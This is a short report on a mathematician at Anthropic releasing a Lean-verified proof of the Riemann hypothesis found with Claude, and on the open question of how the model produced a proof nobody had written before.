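In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found the proof with Claude, as Understanding AI (2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain a language for computer-checked mathematics and its main library, certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

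Claude cannot have copied this proof from its training data, because nobody had proved the hypothesis before. The proof is therefore a counterexample to the general claim that language models can only recite solutions people have already written down.

How Claude learned to do this is still unknown. It may have learned general methods from the proofs in its pretraining corpus, or developed new ones during reinforcement learning on problems that a program can check. It may also have combined known results in many ways and kept the few attempts that worked. Alpöge's guidance also contributed. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge as saying that he directed the approach until Claude pulled far ahead near the end.

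The computer check confirms that each step of the proof follows from earlier ones, however Claude produced it, so it doesn't help to choose between these explanations. To find out how Claude produced the proof, researchers would need its training data, saved versions of the model from different stages of training and a record of its failed attempts.
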